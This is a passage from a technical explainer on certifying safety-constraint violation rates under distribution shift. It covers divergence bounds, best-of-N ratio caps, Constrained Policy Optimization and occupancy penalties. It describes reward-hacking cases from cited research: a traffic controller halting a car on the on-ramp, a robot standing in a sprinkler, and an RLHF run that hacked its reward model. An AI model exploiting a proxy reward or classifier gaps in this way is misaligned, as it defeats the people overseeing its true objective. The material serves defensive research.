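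ε′ ≤ (KL + ln(1 + ε(eᶜ − 1))) / c

The best c reproduces the exact limit, and a rough guess often does nearly as well. Here c = 4 gives 19.3%.

Other closed-form bounds are looser. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) lists several, including (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/ε), which gives 23.1%. Many derivations instead use Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2). The resulting bound is 52%, which is looser than the total variation bound because Pinsker's inequality also overestimates TV.

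The average in the KL divergence must run over the new policy's visits, so the divergence is infinite if the new policy visits any state that the reference policy never does. The logarithms must be natural, so a KL reported in bits has to be multiplied by 0.69 first.

### The tail form

A single extreme ratio can ruin Cε even if the new policy hardly ever meets it. The tail form deals with extreme ratios separately. Choose a threshold N and split M in two. Where w is at most N, the missed violations make up at most Nε of the new policy's visits. Where w exceeds N, they make up at most everything the new policy does there. So

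ε′ ≤ Nε + ρ₁(w > N)

*Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) calls this a standard change-of-measure bound and uses the threshold that minimizes it. In the three-region example, the best threshold is N = 10. Nothing lies above that threshold, and the bound is again 5%.

Now suppose the new policy moves 0.1% of its visits from the common region to a fourth region that the reference policy never enters. C, χ² and KL all become infinite, while the tail form gives 5% + 0.1% = 5.1%. If the reference policy instead enters the fourth region once in a million visits, the ratio there is 1,000 and Cε is 500%. The chi-squared bound is then 12.8%, the KL bound is 19.4%, and the tail form still gives 5.1%.

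The tail form can be sharpened by counting only the excess above the threshold:

ε′ ≤ Nε + Σ max(ρ₁ − Nρ₀, 0)

This holds because ρ₁ is nowhere greater than Nρ₀ plus the excess. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, use the total excess as a distance called the E-gamma divergence. With the best threshold, the bound equals the exact worst case. For ε = 2% in the three-region example, N = 4.44 gives 8.9% + 5.6%, which matches, up to rounding, the 14.4% found earlier by placing the errors as badly as possible.

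KL alone is enough to bound the tail. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the new policy's mass at ratios of N or more is at most KL/ln(N/e). Putting this into the tail form with the best N gives a bound of about 36% in the example, which is looser than the 19.2% from inverting the binary divergence directly. Total variation also bounds the tail mass, by TV · N/(N − 1), but putting this into the tail form gives a weaker result than ε + TV. Total variation does not bound the ratio itself. For example, moving 1% of visits to a state that the reference policy never enters produces a TV of only 1% but an infinite ratio.

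### How each bound responds to a better classifier

The next table repeats the example with a classifier that misses a tenth as many violations.

| Inequality | Limit on ε′ | ε = 0.5% | ε = 0.05% | Infinite or useless when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ε + TV | 40.5% | 40.05% | many visits have moved, wherever they went |
| Maximum ratio | Cε | 5% | 0.5% | one passed pair is far rarer in the reference data |
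| Chi-squared | ε + √(ε(1 − ε)χ²) | 10.6% | 3.3% | the ratio has a heavy tail |
| Kullback–Leibler | by inversion | 19.2% | 11.8% | the new policy enters unvisited states, or ε is not tiny |
| Tail form, N = 10 | Nε + tail mass | 5% | 0.5% | much of the new policy's mass has a high ratio |

The tenfold improvement divides the ratio bound by ten, the chi-squared bound by about three and the KL bound by less than two. It barely changes the total variation bound. A developer who can only control KL therefore gets much less from expensive spending on labels and classifier training than one who can cap the ratio.

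The policy in the earlier speed example has no overlap with the reference policy, so the ratio, χ² and KL are infinite, TV is 1, and the tail mass is 100% at every threshold. None of the five inequalities therefore certifies the policy, which is the correct result.

In practice, ε is an upper limit estimated from labels, so the limit on ε′ holds with the same confidence. If 1,000 labels reveal no missed violation, the limit on ε is 0.3%, and a ratio of 10 makes the limit on ε′ 3%.

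### Importance weighting

These inequalities belong to the theory of importance weighting, a method for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another. If w is known at each labelled visit, one can weight each missed violation by w before averaging. The expected value of this average is exactly ε′, because multiplying ρ₀ by w gives ρ₁. Unlike the five inequalities, this estimate depends on where the errors occur. In the example, it would be about 0.28% if all the errors were in the common region.

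The difficulty is its variance. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, started from the observation that reweighting sometimes fails in practice, and looked for the conditions under which it works. They show that the variance of the weights is the quantity called χ² above. For a fixed classifier, n labels and weights no larger than C, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

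ε′ ≤ weighted estimate + 2C ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2(1 + χ²) ln(1/δ)/n)

With the example's values, 1,000 labels and 95% confidence, the two added terms come to 15.5 percentage points. If those labels contain no missed violation, the weighted estimate is zero and the limit is 15.5%, compared with 3% from the ratio bound. Weighting becomes worthwhile with more data. With 100,000 labels, the two terms add about 1.4 points, so errors confined to the common region would give a limit near 1.7%, well below the 5% obtained by ignoring their location.

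Cortes and colleagues also explain why the maximum ratio is so often infinite. For two bell curves with the same width and different centres, the ratio grows without limit far out on one side, so C is infinite even when the curves overlap heavily. The chi-squared divergence remains finite. It is about 1.72 when the centres are one standard deviation apart, and ε = 0.5% then gives a bound of 9.7%. The true worst case, with all errors where the ratio is largest, is 5.8%.

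For bell curves, chi-squared becomes infinite when the reference curve's standard deviation is below about 0.71 times the new one's. The paper reports experiments on both sides of this threshold, using classifiers trained on reweighted data. At a ratio of 0.3, the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 examples, while at 0.75 the classifiers learned fairly quickly. This is a reason to collect labels from a reference policy that explores more widely than the new policy.

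### Obtaining the distance

In the example, the distances were calculated from a table of known probabilities. Chen, Huang and colleagues point out that neither KL nor the tail mass can be estimated in general, because both depend on an unknown density, unless the models' log-probabilities are available. They usually are for two language models answering the same prompts. For any response, subtracting the reference model's log-probability from the new model's gives ln w.

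One can then sample responses from the new model and compute w for each. The average of ln w estimates KL, and the average of w estimates 1 + χ². The second estimate is unreliable because a few rare responses with huge w may account for most of the true value and may all be missing from the sample. The largest w in the sample is only a lower bound on C.

The tail mass is easier to certify because it is a proportion, so the exact binomial limit applies. Suppose that 1,000 labelled responses from the reference model contain no missed violation, and that 3,700 responses from the new model all have ratios of at most 10, a threshold fixed in advance. Then ε is at most 0.37% and the tail mass is at most 0.1%, each with 97.5% confidence. Together these give ε′ ≤ 10 × 0.37% + 0.1% = 3.8% with at least 95% confidence. This bound requires no labels for the new model's responses.

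Measuring the tail itself matters more when responses are long. The ratio for a response is a product over all its tokens, the word fragments that a language model generates one at a time. Chen, Huang and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task and compared the distribution of the training data with that of the trained model. KL grew in proportion to sequence length but the tail mass did not depend on length, so a large KL does not imply a large tail.

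When an agent acts over many steps, the probabilities of the states it visits depend on the environment and are seldom known. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) trains a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the two policies' visits apart, and uses it to approximate the chi-squared divergence between their occupancy measures. The paper proves that if an imperfect reward correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's visits, optimising the imperfect reward minus a suitable chi-squared penalty guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true reward.

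They tested the penalty in simulations of traffic control, pandemic response and blood-glucose regulation, and in RLHF. Chi-squared penalties tended to be less sensitive than KL penalties to the weight the developer chose, and they often led to higher true reward. A discriminator that fails to detect a difference between the policies underestimates the divergence, so the estimate can guide training but cannot serve as an upper bound for certification.

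### Best-of-N sampling caps the ratio

Some methods of building the new policy limit the density ratio in advance. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. It can return a given response only if that response is among the N draws, which happens with probability at most N times the response's probability under the reference policy. The density ratio therefore never exceeds N. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove this bound in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* as a step in their analysis.

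The argument does not depend on how the method chooses among the draws, so it also covers a rule that discards every response the cost classifier flags and returns the remaining one with the highest reward. If the classifier flags all N, the system can give a fixed refusal, provided the refusal is safe.

Suppose that the missed-violation rate is 0.1% and N is 64. The new rate is then at most 6.4%. The worst case comes very close to this. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact distribution of the returned response. If the missed violations are the top-scoring 0.1% of responses, the method returns one whenever at least one appears among the draws, which happens with probability

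1 − (1 − 0.001)⁶⁴ = 6.2%

How often missed violations occur under best-of-N depends heavily on their scores. When each response is improbable, a response that outscores a share u of the reference policy's responses has a density ratio of N·u^(N−1). For N = 64, this ratio exceeds 1 only in roughly the top 6% of scores and is practically zero at the median. Missed violations with ordinary scores therefore almost disappear, while those with the highest scores become up to 64 times as frequent. If breaking the constraint earns reward, as in the speed example, missed violations will tend to have high scores, so it makes sense to plan for the worst case.

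Other distances give far weaker bounds for the same policy. A widely used formula gives the KL divergence of best-of-N as ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 3.17 for N = 64. Beirami and colleagues prove that this is only an upper limit. With two equally likely responses, for instance, the true KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, however large N is. An upper limit on KL is still valid here, but if a developer reports only that limit, inverting the binary divergence gives a missed-violation rate of up to 56%. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a limit on the Rényi divergence that implies 1 + χ² ≤ N²/(2N − 1), or about 32. The chi-squared bound is then 17.8%.

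### Coverage coefficients and their lower bounds

Huang and colleagues ask how well any method can do when it samples from a reference policy and relies on an imperfect reward model. Their answers depend on two coverage coefficients. The uniform coefficient is the maximum ratio C. The average coefficient, written K here, is the mean of the ratio over the new policy's responses, which equals 1 + χ². In the three-region example, C is 10 and K is 3.06. Huang and colleagues define χ² with an extra factor of one half, so their values need doubling before they go into the formulas above.

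The paper measures the reward model by its mean squared error on the reference policy's responses. Its results apply to costs if every safe response has a reward of 1 and every unsafe one has a reward of 0. The squared error is then 1 when the classifier's verdict is wrong and 0 when it is right, so the mean squared error is the classifier's overall error rate e, which includes false alarms as well as missed violations. A policy's violation rate is the reward it loses relative to a policy that never violates the constraint.

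Leaving out constants and logarithms, the paper's upper bound on the loss of best-of-N relative to a comparison policy with average coefficient K is K/N + √(Ne). As N grows, the first term shrinks because the draws are more likely to include a good response, and the second grows because they also include more responses that the model scores wrongly. Choosing N to minimize the sum gives a bound of about (Ke)^(1/3). If the comparison policy also has a finite uniform coefficient C, setting N near C lowers the bound to about √(Ce).

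The lower bounds show that no method can avoid the dependence on coverage. For any method, Huang and colleagues construct a true reward and a reward model for which the loss is at least a quarter of √(Ke). They also show that best-of-N cannot in general do better than e^(1/3), even with the best N. In their experiments on grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-N first rose with N and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

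The lower bounds need care when the cost is binary, because they rely on rewards that can be slightly wrong and a binary verdict cannot be. In one construction, a bad response has probability 1/(2N) under the reference policy, and the reward model overstates its value by √(Ne). Best-of-N draws this response at least 39% of the time, so the loss is proportional to √(Ne). To pass an unsafe response of that probability, a binary classifier must have a missed-violation rate of at least 1/(2N), or 0.78% for N = 64. The new policy's missed-violation rate is then about 39%, while the ratio bound is 50%.

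At smaller error rates, the linear bound Nε is much tighter than the square root. With ε = 0.1% and N = 64, Nε is 6.4%, while √(Nε) is 25%. Applying the published reward bound directly to a cost classifier would therefore give a figure that is valid, apart from its unstated constants, but about four times the linear bound. For binary costs, the square root is unavoidable only when the average coefficient is known and the maximum ratio is not, as in the example of the policy that enters M 21 times as often.

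Huang and colleagues also propose a method that avoids the decline at large N. It aims at the policy that maximises the modelled reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. That policy multiplies each response's reference probability by

max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β)

where r̂ is the modelled reward and λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The loss is about √(Ke), which matches the lower bound for all methods, and drawing more samples does not make this guarantee worse.

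The multiplier is the density ratio, so a cap on it limits how much the cost classifier's error can grow under the new policy. If modelled rewards lie between 0 and 1, the multiplier cannot exceed 1 + 1/β. With β = 0.1 the cap is 11, so a missed-violation rate of 0.1% can grow to at most 1.1%. With a KL penalty, the multiplier is instead proportional to exp(r̂/β). With β = 0.1 it can approach e¹⁰, or about 22,000, if high-scoring responses are rare enough, and the ratio bound is then useless.

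## How changes in actions add up to changes in states

The transfer inequalities depend on how far the new policy's visits have moved, but training methods usually control how far its choice of action may move in each state. A small change in actions can produce a large change in visits, because each action affects every later state. For example, if a controller starts giving a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at every step, the patient's blood glucose can drift far outside the healthy range.

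### The horizon factor

The action distance in a state is the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities there, and a is its average over the reference policy's state visits. A side-by-side comparison shows how far apart the two policies' state visits can be when a is small.

Run both policies from the same starting state and make their random choices agree as often as possible. In a state with an action distance of 1%, they can pick the same action 99% of the time. While they agree, they stay in the same state. Now end the run with probability 1 − γ after every step, as in the picture of the occupancy measure. The two runs can end in different states only if the policies picked different actions at some earlier step. A difference at step t matters only if the run continues past that step, which has probability γᵗ⁺¹. By the union bound, the chance of ending in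 different states is at most

Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ E[action distance at step t] = γa/(1 − γ)

and therefore

TV between state occupancies ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · a

Achiam and colleagues prove this as a lemma that they believed to be new. They write it with 2γ/(1 − γ), because they add up absolute differences, which gives twice the total variation. Their proof uses matrices. If P and P′ hold the transition probabilities under the two policies, and d and d′ their state occupancies, then

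d′ − d = γ (I − γP′)⁻¹ (P′ − P) d

The term (P′ − P)d is the effect of changing the actions for one step, and the inverse matrix carries that effect through the rest of the run. The matrix can multiply the effect by at most 1/(1 − γ).

Missed violations depend on the action as well as the state. The last action gives the two runs one more chance to differ, so the total variation between state-action occupancies is at most a/(1 − γ), and

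ε′ ≤ ε + a/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, an average action distance of 1% adds 100 percentage points to the bound, which makes it uninformative. To add only one point, the new policy must agree with the reference policy on all but one step in 10,000.

### From Kakade and Langford to Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues build on an identity that they credit to Kakade and Langford (2002). The advantage of an action is the extra discounted cost of taking it once and then following the old policy, compared with following the old policy throughout. The identity is

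new policy's cost − old policy's cost = average advantage / (1 − γ)

where the average runs over the new policy's states and actions. It is exact, but a developer who has not yet run the new policy has no sample of its states. Kakade and Langford showed that the old policy's states give the right answer to first order when the change is small. Pirotta and co-authors (2013) and Schulman and co-authors (2015) bounded the remaining error using the largest action distance in any state. The 2017 paper replaces the largest distance with the average, which the old policy's runs are enough to estimate.

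The derivation takes three steps. Let ε_C be the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected advantage.

1. Averaging over the old states instead of the new ones changes the average advantage by at most 2ε_C times the total variation between the state occupancies.
2. The horizon factor limits that total variation to γa/(1 − γ).
3. Constrained Policy Optimization limits the average KL divergence between the action choices to δ. By Pinsker's inequality, a is then at most √(δ/2).

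Suppose an update meets the cost limit d when judged on the old policy's states. Its actual discounted cost is then at most

d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) turns a per-step average into a total, and the other is the horizon factor. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.1, the second term is about 140. Violating the constraint at every step gives the largest possible discounted cost, 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. The paper's experiments used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995. With ε_C = 0.1, the term is about 563 against a maximum cost of 200, and reducing it to 1 would require δ of about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

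Holding ε_C fixed overstates the error from small updates. The old policy's expected advantage is zero in every state, so ε_C also shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one, and the error falls roughly with the square of the action distance. In the experiments, the cost followed its limit almost exactly in the two simplest tasks. In most of the others, the researchers added a safety margin, an extra cost equal to or proportional to the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 20 steps. The margin almost completely made up for the approximation errors.

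Later work keeps the same factor. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a threshold, using Cantelli's inequality to bound that probability from the cost's mean and variance. Their worst-case theorem contains √(2δ)γ/(1 − γ)², and they note that the bound loosens as γ approaches 1 unless δ shrinks too. They also note that both theorems leave out the error from estimating advantages and costs from sampled runs.

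Both theorems also assume the cost is known. If training uses a classifier's output as the cost, the theorem limits only the flagged rate, and the missed-violation rate must be added to bound the real violation rate. For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the action distance can be as large as √0.005, or 7.1%, so the limit on the missed-violation rate is ε plus 707 percentage points.

### Why the factor cannot be much smaller

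For example, suppose a reference policy always stays on a path, and a new policy leaves the path with probability 1% per step and enters an absorbing state, which it can never leave. The average action distance is 1%, so with γ = 0.99 the bound on the total variation between state occupancies is 99%.

The new policy is still on the path at step t with probability 0.99ᵗ. Its discounted share of visits on the path is 0.01/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50%, and the rest are in the absorbing state. The bound is therefore too high by a factor of about two. With a leaving probability of 0.1%, the bound is 9.9% and the true share is 9.0%. The ratio of the bound to the true share approaches one as the change gets smaller, so no bound proportional to the average action distance can have a smaller factor. If the classifier allows the absorbing state but the true constraint forbids it, a leaving probability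 of 1% raises the missed-violation rate from zero to about 50%.

An ordinary training update can have a similar effect. If the reference policy already leaves the path with probability 0.2% per step, 16.5% of its visits are to the absorbing state. For a new policy that leaves with probability 1%, the share is 50%. The average KL divergence between their action choices is about 0.007, below the usual limit of 0.01. If the cost classifier labels the absorbing state as safe, it does not penalise this update.

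Capping the ratio of action probabilities at each step does not solve the problem, because the ratios multiply over a run. If the new policy is 1% more likely than the reference policy to pick each action in a sequence, a 100-step sequence becomes about 2.7 times as likely, and a 500-step sequence about 145 times as likely.

### Adding up the KL divergence

KL divergences add along a run, which gives a more useful bound. Laidlaw and colleagues prove an exact rule for deterministic environments in which only one sequence of actions leads to each state. The KL divergence between the two occupancy measures then equals the discounted sum of the per-step KL divergences between the action choices. Text generation fits this description if the state is all the text so far. In other environments several histories can lead to the same state, and merging them can only lower the divergence, so the sum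 is still an upper limit:

KL between occupancies ≤ κ/(1 − γ)

Here κ is the per-step KL divergence averaged over the new policy's visits. With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the occupancy KL is at most 1. For ε = 0.5%, inverting the binary divergence then limits ε′ to about 30%, whereas the total variation bound was far above 100%. With κ = 0.001, the limit on ε′ is 6.2%.

The average has to be taken over the states the new policy visits, while the limit in Constrained Policy Optimization uses the states the old policy visits. A developer can measure κ without safety labels by running the new policy and comparing the two policies' action probabilities at each step.

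### Correlated Proxies and the occupancy penalty

A trainer can also penalise the distance between occupancies directly, as Laidlaw and colleagues do when the reward is a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward. They call a proxy r-correlated if its ordinary correlation with the true reward, over the reference policy's visits, is a positive number r. This allows the two rewards to differ by any amount where the reference policy never goes. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

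For a cost classifier, the learned reward is minus the classifier's verdict and the true reward is minus the true cost, so r is the correlation between verdicts and labels in the reference sample. Classifiers with the same accuracy can have very different values of r. Suppose two classifiers are each tested on a different sample of 10,000 labelled visits. The first misses 50 of 100 violations and raises 50 false alarms, so it is 99% accurate and has r = 0.49. The second misses 100 of 2,000 violations and raises no false alarms, so it is also 99% accurate but has r = 0.97.

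Their main theorem applies to any new policy that stays within the states and actions the reference policy visits. Measure each gain over the reference policy in standard deviations of that reward over the reference policy's visits. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. The proof resembles that of the chi-squared inequality. Rescale both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's visits. The rescaled proxy minus r times the rescaled true reward then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By Cauchy–Schwarz, its average over the new policy's visits is at most √(1 − r²) · √χ². That average equals the proxy gain minus r times the true gain, and rearranging gives the theorem.

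With r = 0.95 and χ² = 2.06, the value from the three-region example, the penalty is √(0.0975 × 2.06), or about 0.45. The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement in the true reward only if the proxy rises by more than 0.45 standard deviations. If the proxy does not rise, the true reward may fall by up to 0.47 standard deviations, which is the penalty divided by r. If the proxy rises by one standard deviation, the true reward rises by at least 0.58 standard deviations.

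For a binary cost, the theorem adds little to the chi-squared inequality. Suppose 5% of the reference policy's visits are unsafe, and the classifier flags 90% of these and no safe visits. Then ε is 0.5% and r is about 0.95. If χ² is 2.06 and the new policy's flagged rate is zero, the theorem bounds its violation rate at 10.7%, compared with 10.6% from the chi-squared inequality. The theorem is mainly useful for graded rewards and as a training objective. The trainer maximises the proxy minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. This may not succeed, because in some cases constructed in the paper, a better policy exists but the guaranteed gain can never exceed zero.

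### Why a penalty on actions gives no such guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action choices can offer a comparable guarantee. Their result covers every f-divergence and any strictly increasing function of the average divergence that is zero at zero. The f-divergences include total variation, KL and chi-squared. For each such penalty, they construct an environment in which some policy improves the penalised objective but earns less true reward than the reference policy.

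The environment has four states:

| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Available moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | stay |
| B | −1 | −1 | stay |
| C | +1 | −1 | stay, or go to D |
| D | −1 | +1 | stay |

The reference policy leaves C with probability 1 − γ per step, and the new policy leaves with probability 2(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and starting probabilities chosen so that r = 0.5, doubling the leaving probability from 1% to 2% cuts C's share of visits from 12.5% to 8.3% and raises D's share from 12.5% to 16.7%. The proxy reward rises by 0.083, and the true reward falls by the same amount.

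With γ = 0.999, the leaving probability rises only from 0.1% to 0.2%, yet the shares of visits change by almost the same amounts. As γ approaches 1, the difference between the action choices shrinks to zero, and so does any fixed penalty on it, but the loss of true reward remains. The occupancy penalty does not have this weakness. Here χ² between the state occupancies is about 0.028, so the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain is at least 0.14, but the actual gain is 0.083.

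The proof fixes the penalty first and then picks an environment with a long enough horizon, so the result may not apply to a penalty that grows with the horizon. For bounded rewards, limiting κ/(1 − γ) limits the loss because it limits the KL divergence between occupancies. The result is therefore a reason not to reuse a penalty coefficient from short tasks in long ones.

### What the penalties achieved

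Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. In traffic control, the proxy is average speed, and the true reward is higher for shorter commutes. Without a penalty, a controlled car learned to stop on the on-ramp forever, which let highway traffic move freely. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political damage from lockdown decisions, and the glucose proxy gives the price of insulin more weight than the patient's health. In the RLHF task, the proxy is a small reward model and the true reward is a much larger one. In a small grid world, a robot is supposed to water tomatoes, but it also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered.

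The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action penalty, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
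| Action penalty, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State occupancy penalty, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| State occupancy penalty, χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| State-action occupancy penalty, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| State-action occupancy penalty, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

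The effect of the horizon is clearest in glucose control. Optimising the proxy without a penalty gave a true reward of −599, far below the reference policy's −72.6. With the chi-squared action penalty, the true reward was −74.8, no better than the reference policy. With the occupancy penalty, it was −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward.

Occupancy penalties have a smaller advantage in other tasks. In traffic control, the action penalties came close to the best result and clearly beat the chi-squared penalty on state occupancy alone. In the pandemic task, even the best occupancy penalty achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement.

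These figures also overstate how well every penalty would perform in practice, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the best coefficient for each one. A developer who does not know the true reward cannot do this, and the choice of coefficient matters. In traffic control, halving the best coefficient for the state-action chi-squared penalty left the median almost unchanged at −1.35, but raised the standard deviation across runs to about 30. Halving it again gave a median of −54.

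The RLHF column has no separate occupancy results because action and occupancy divergences are the same when each prompt gets one response. The choice between chi-squared and KL divergence still mattered. When a language model judged the trained models against the reference model, the chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of comparisons. The KL runs won between 12% and 54%, because one of the five ended in reward hacking. The paper predicts that action and occupancy penalties will differ for language models too, once developers train them over long conversations or with tools.

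### The exact worst case over correlated rewards

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the lowest true reward that the correlation allows. Let x be the proxy gain in standard deviations. Over all true rewards that have correlation r with the proxy,

true gain ≥ r·x − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − x²)

The formula follows from treating the two rescaled rewards and the function w − 1, where w is the density ratio, as vectors. The angle θ between the rewards has cosine r. The vector w − 1 has length √χ² and makes an angle φ with the proxy, where cos φ = x/√χ². In the worst case, the true reward lies in the same plane as the other two vectors, on the opposite side of the proxy from w − 1, so the angle between the true reward and w − 1 is θ + φ. The true gain is then √χ² · cos(θ + φ), which expands to the formula.

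With r = 0.95, χ² = 2.06 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the newer bound gives the exact worst case, a true gain of 0.63, while the earlier theorem gives 0.58. Both bounds cross zero at the same proxy gain, √((1 − r²)χ²), which is 0.45 in this example. The newer bound therefore guarantees an improvement in the same cases as the older one, and only the size of the guaranteed improvement differs. In the binary cost example, the newer bound lowers the limit on the violation rate from 10.7% to 10.5%.

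Liu and colleagues train policies to maximise this worst case and report better worst-case returns than the original method. A second variant assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. A developer can then see from the worst-case weights which features the policy is exploiting. This variant lost its advantage when the true reward included features absent from training, while the general version was hardly affected.

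Their worst-case figures depend on r, and they know of no principled way to choose it. They tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 in traffic control to 0.9 in glucose control. This procedure tunes training without measuring the proxy. With a cost classifier, a developer can estimate r from labelled reference data and use a lower confidence limit, since too low a value only makes the bound more cautious. The developer still has to make the usual allowance for having selected the policy.

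### Estimating the density ratio

Both methods need the density ratio at the states the policy visits, which they estimate with a discriminator. The trainer collects visits from both policies and trains a network to output a number D(s, a) that minimises

average of ln(1 + e^(−D)) over the new policy's visits + average of ln(1 + e^D) over the reference policy's visits

At a single state and action, this loss is ρ₁ ln(1 + e^(−D)) + ρ₀ ln(1 + e^D). Its derivative is zero when e^D = ρ₁/ρ₀, so a perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of the density ratio. The average of e^D − 1 over the new policy's visits then estimates χ².

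Training can stop far short of that ideal. A discriminator that outputs zero everywhere does not distinguish the two policies, and its loss is 2 ln 2, about 1.39. Liu and colleagues found that the discriminator loss in the original traffic experiment stayed flat at around 1.4. Two nearly identical policies would also produce this loss, but when they trained the discriminator for much longer in their own traffic runs, its loss fell below 0.2. Retraining the original method with a better discriminator also made its policies spend less time on states and actions that the reference policy never visited. In the glucose task, however, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the discriminator's output with the exact log ratio and found a good match.

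More training cannot replace missing data. Suppose a region receives 0.1% of the new policy's visits, and a sample of 10,000 visits from each policy contains 10 from the new policy there and none from the reference policy. By the 3/n rule, the reference policy's share is at most 0.03%, so the ratio of the new policy's share to the reference policy's is probably at least about 3. The sample sets no upper limit on the ratio, since 100 and infinity fit the data almost equally well. The network's output there depends on how it extrapolates from neighbouring states. In regions like this, the ratio could multiply missed violations the most.

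Laidlaw and colleagues clip the discriminator's contribution to the reward and drop the top and bottom 1% of values when they estimate χ². Both fixes keep training stable, but they make the problem worse for anyone who wants a bound. If 0.5% of the new policy's visits have a ratio of 1,000, those visits add 5 to the true χ², and the trimming removes all of them from the estimate.

Liu and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant that reflects the approximation, the average error of the estimated ratio shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the sample size. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as much data. The average is taken over the reference policy's visits, so it excludes regions that policy never enters. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, they found no unvisited states or actions with their discriminator. They caution that the discriminator may have been undertrained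 or unable to detect rare events, and they leave open how to treat unvisited states reliably.

### Keeping the policy where the data are dense

Another approach is to keep the agent away from unfamiliar states. The simplest version allows an action a in state s only if the data density P(s, a) is at least c. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) shows why this fails over many steps. An action can be common in the data and still lead to a state where every available action is rare. The density limit allows that first action, and the agent then has no permitted action left.

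Their remedy borrows from control theory, where a Lyapunov function assigns each state an energy that the controller can always keep from rising. A Lyapunov density model is a continuous function G(s, a) with two properties:

- G(s, a) is at least −ln P(s, a), so a low value guarantees a high density.
- From every state and action, the agent can choose a next action for which G is no higher than it is now.

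If the agent starts with G at or below −ln c, the second property lets it keep G there forever, and the first then guarantees a density of at least c at every step. For each state and action, the least restrictive such function equals −ln P at the rarest point on the future course that best avoids rare states. One can compute it by starting with G equal to −ln P and repeatedly replacing each value with whichever is larger, −ln P at the current state and action or the smallest value of G available at the next step.

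The amount of freedom this leaves depends on the reference policy. Kang and colleagues give the example of a system that spirals outwards unless a controller corrects it. When the data came from random actions centred on zero, the agent could stay at high density only within a very small region, but most of the high-density region remained usable when the data came from a noisy controller that already stabilised the system.

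The guarantee assumes deterministic dynamics and an exact G, but in practice a network has to learn both G and the density from data. The paper also acknowledges that a learned model can be inaccurate even within the data. In the speed example, the density is the same at every speed, so the unsafe policy at 0.65 meets any density limit that permits the reference policy's visits. A minimum on the reference policy's density does not bound the density ratio, because the new policy can concentrate all its visits on one point.

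With a finite number of states and actions, a density floor can rule out missed violations entirely. Suppose every permitted state-action pair accounts for more than 0.3% of the reference policy's visits, and the labels show that the missed-violation rate ε is at most 0.3%. Then no permitted pair can be a missed violation, because a single one would push ε above 0.3%. The new policy's missed-violation rate is therefore zero however it distributes its visits. But at most 333 pairs can each account for more than 0.3% of visits. In a continuous space, no single point has a positive share of visits, so the argument works only if missed violations always fill a region of some minimum size, which is an assumption about the form of the constraint and the classifier.

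## Choosing a policy without invalidating the bound

Developers usually train several policies with different reward weights, penalties and random seeds, then deploy the one that looks best. Choosing a policy this way can invalidate a bound, depending on whether each candidate has its own estimate.

### What selection breaks

The simplest transfer inequality is ε′ ≤ Cε, where C is the maximum density ratio. For a fixed classifier, the set M of missed violations is the same for every policy, so the inequality holds for all policies at once, including one optimised to reach M as often as possible. It therefore requires no correction for the number of policies the optimiser considered.

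The same is true when ε is an upper limit estimated from labels. The limit concerns the classifier and the reference policy, so the same limit applies to every candidate, and the chance that it is wrong stays at 5% however many candidates the developer compares. So the earlier limit of 3%, for 1,000 labels without a miss and a ratio of at most 10, holds whichever policy the developer picks.

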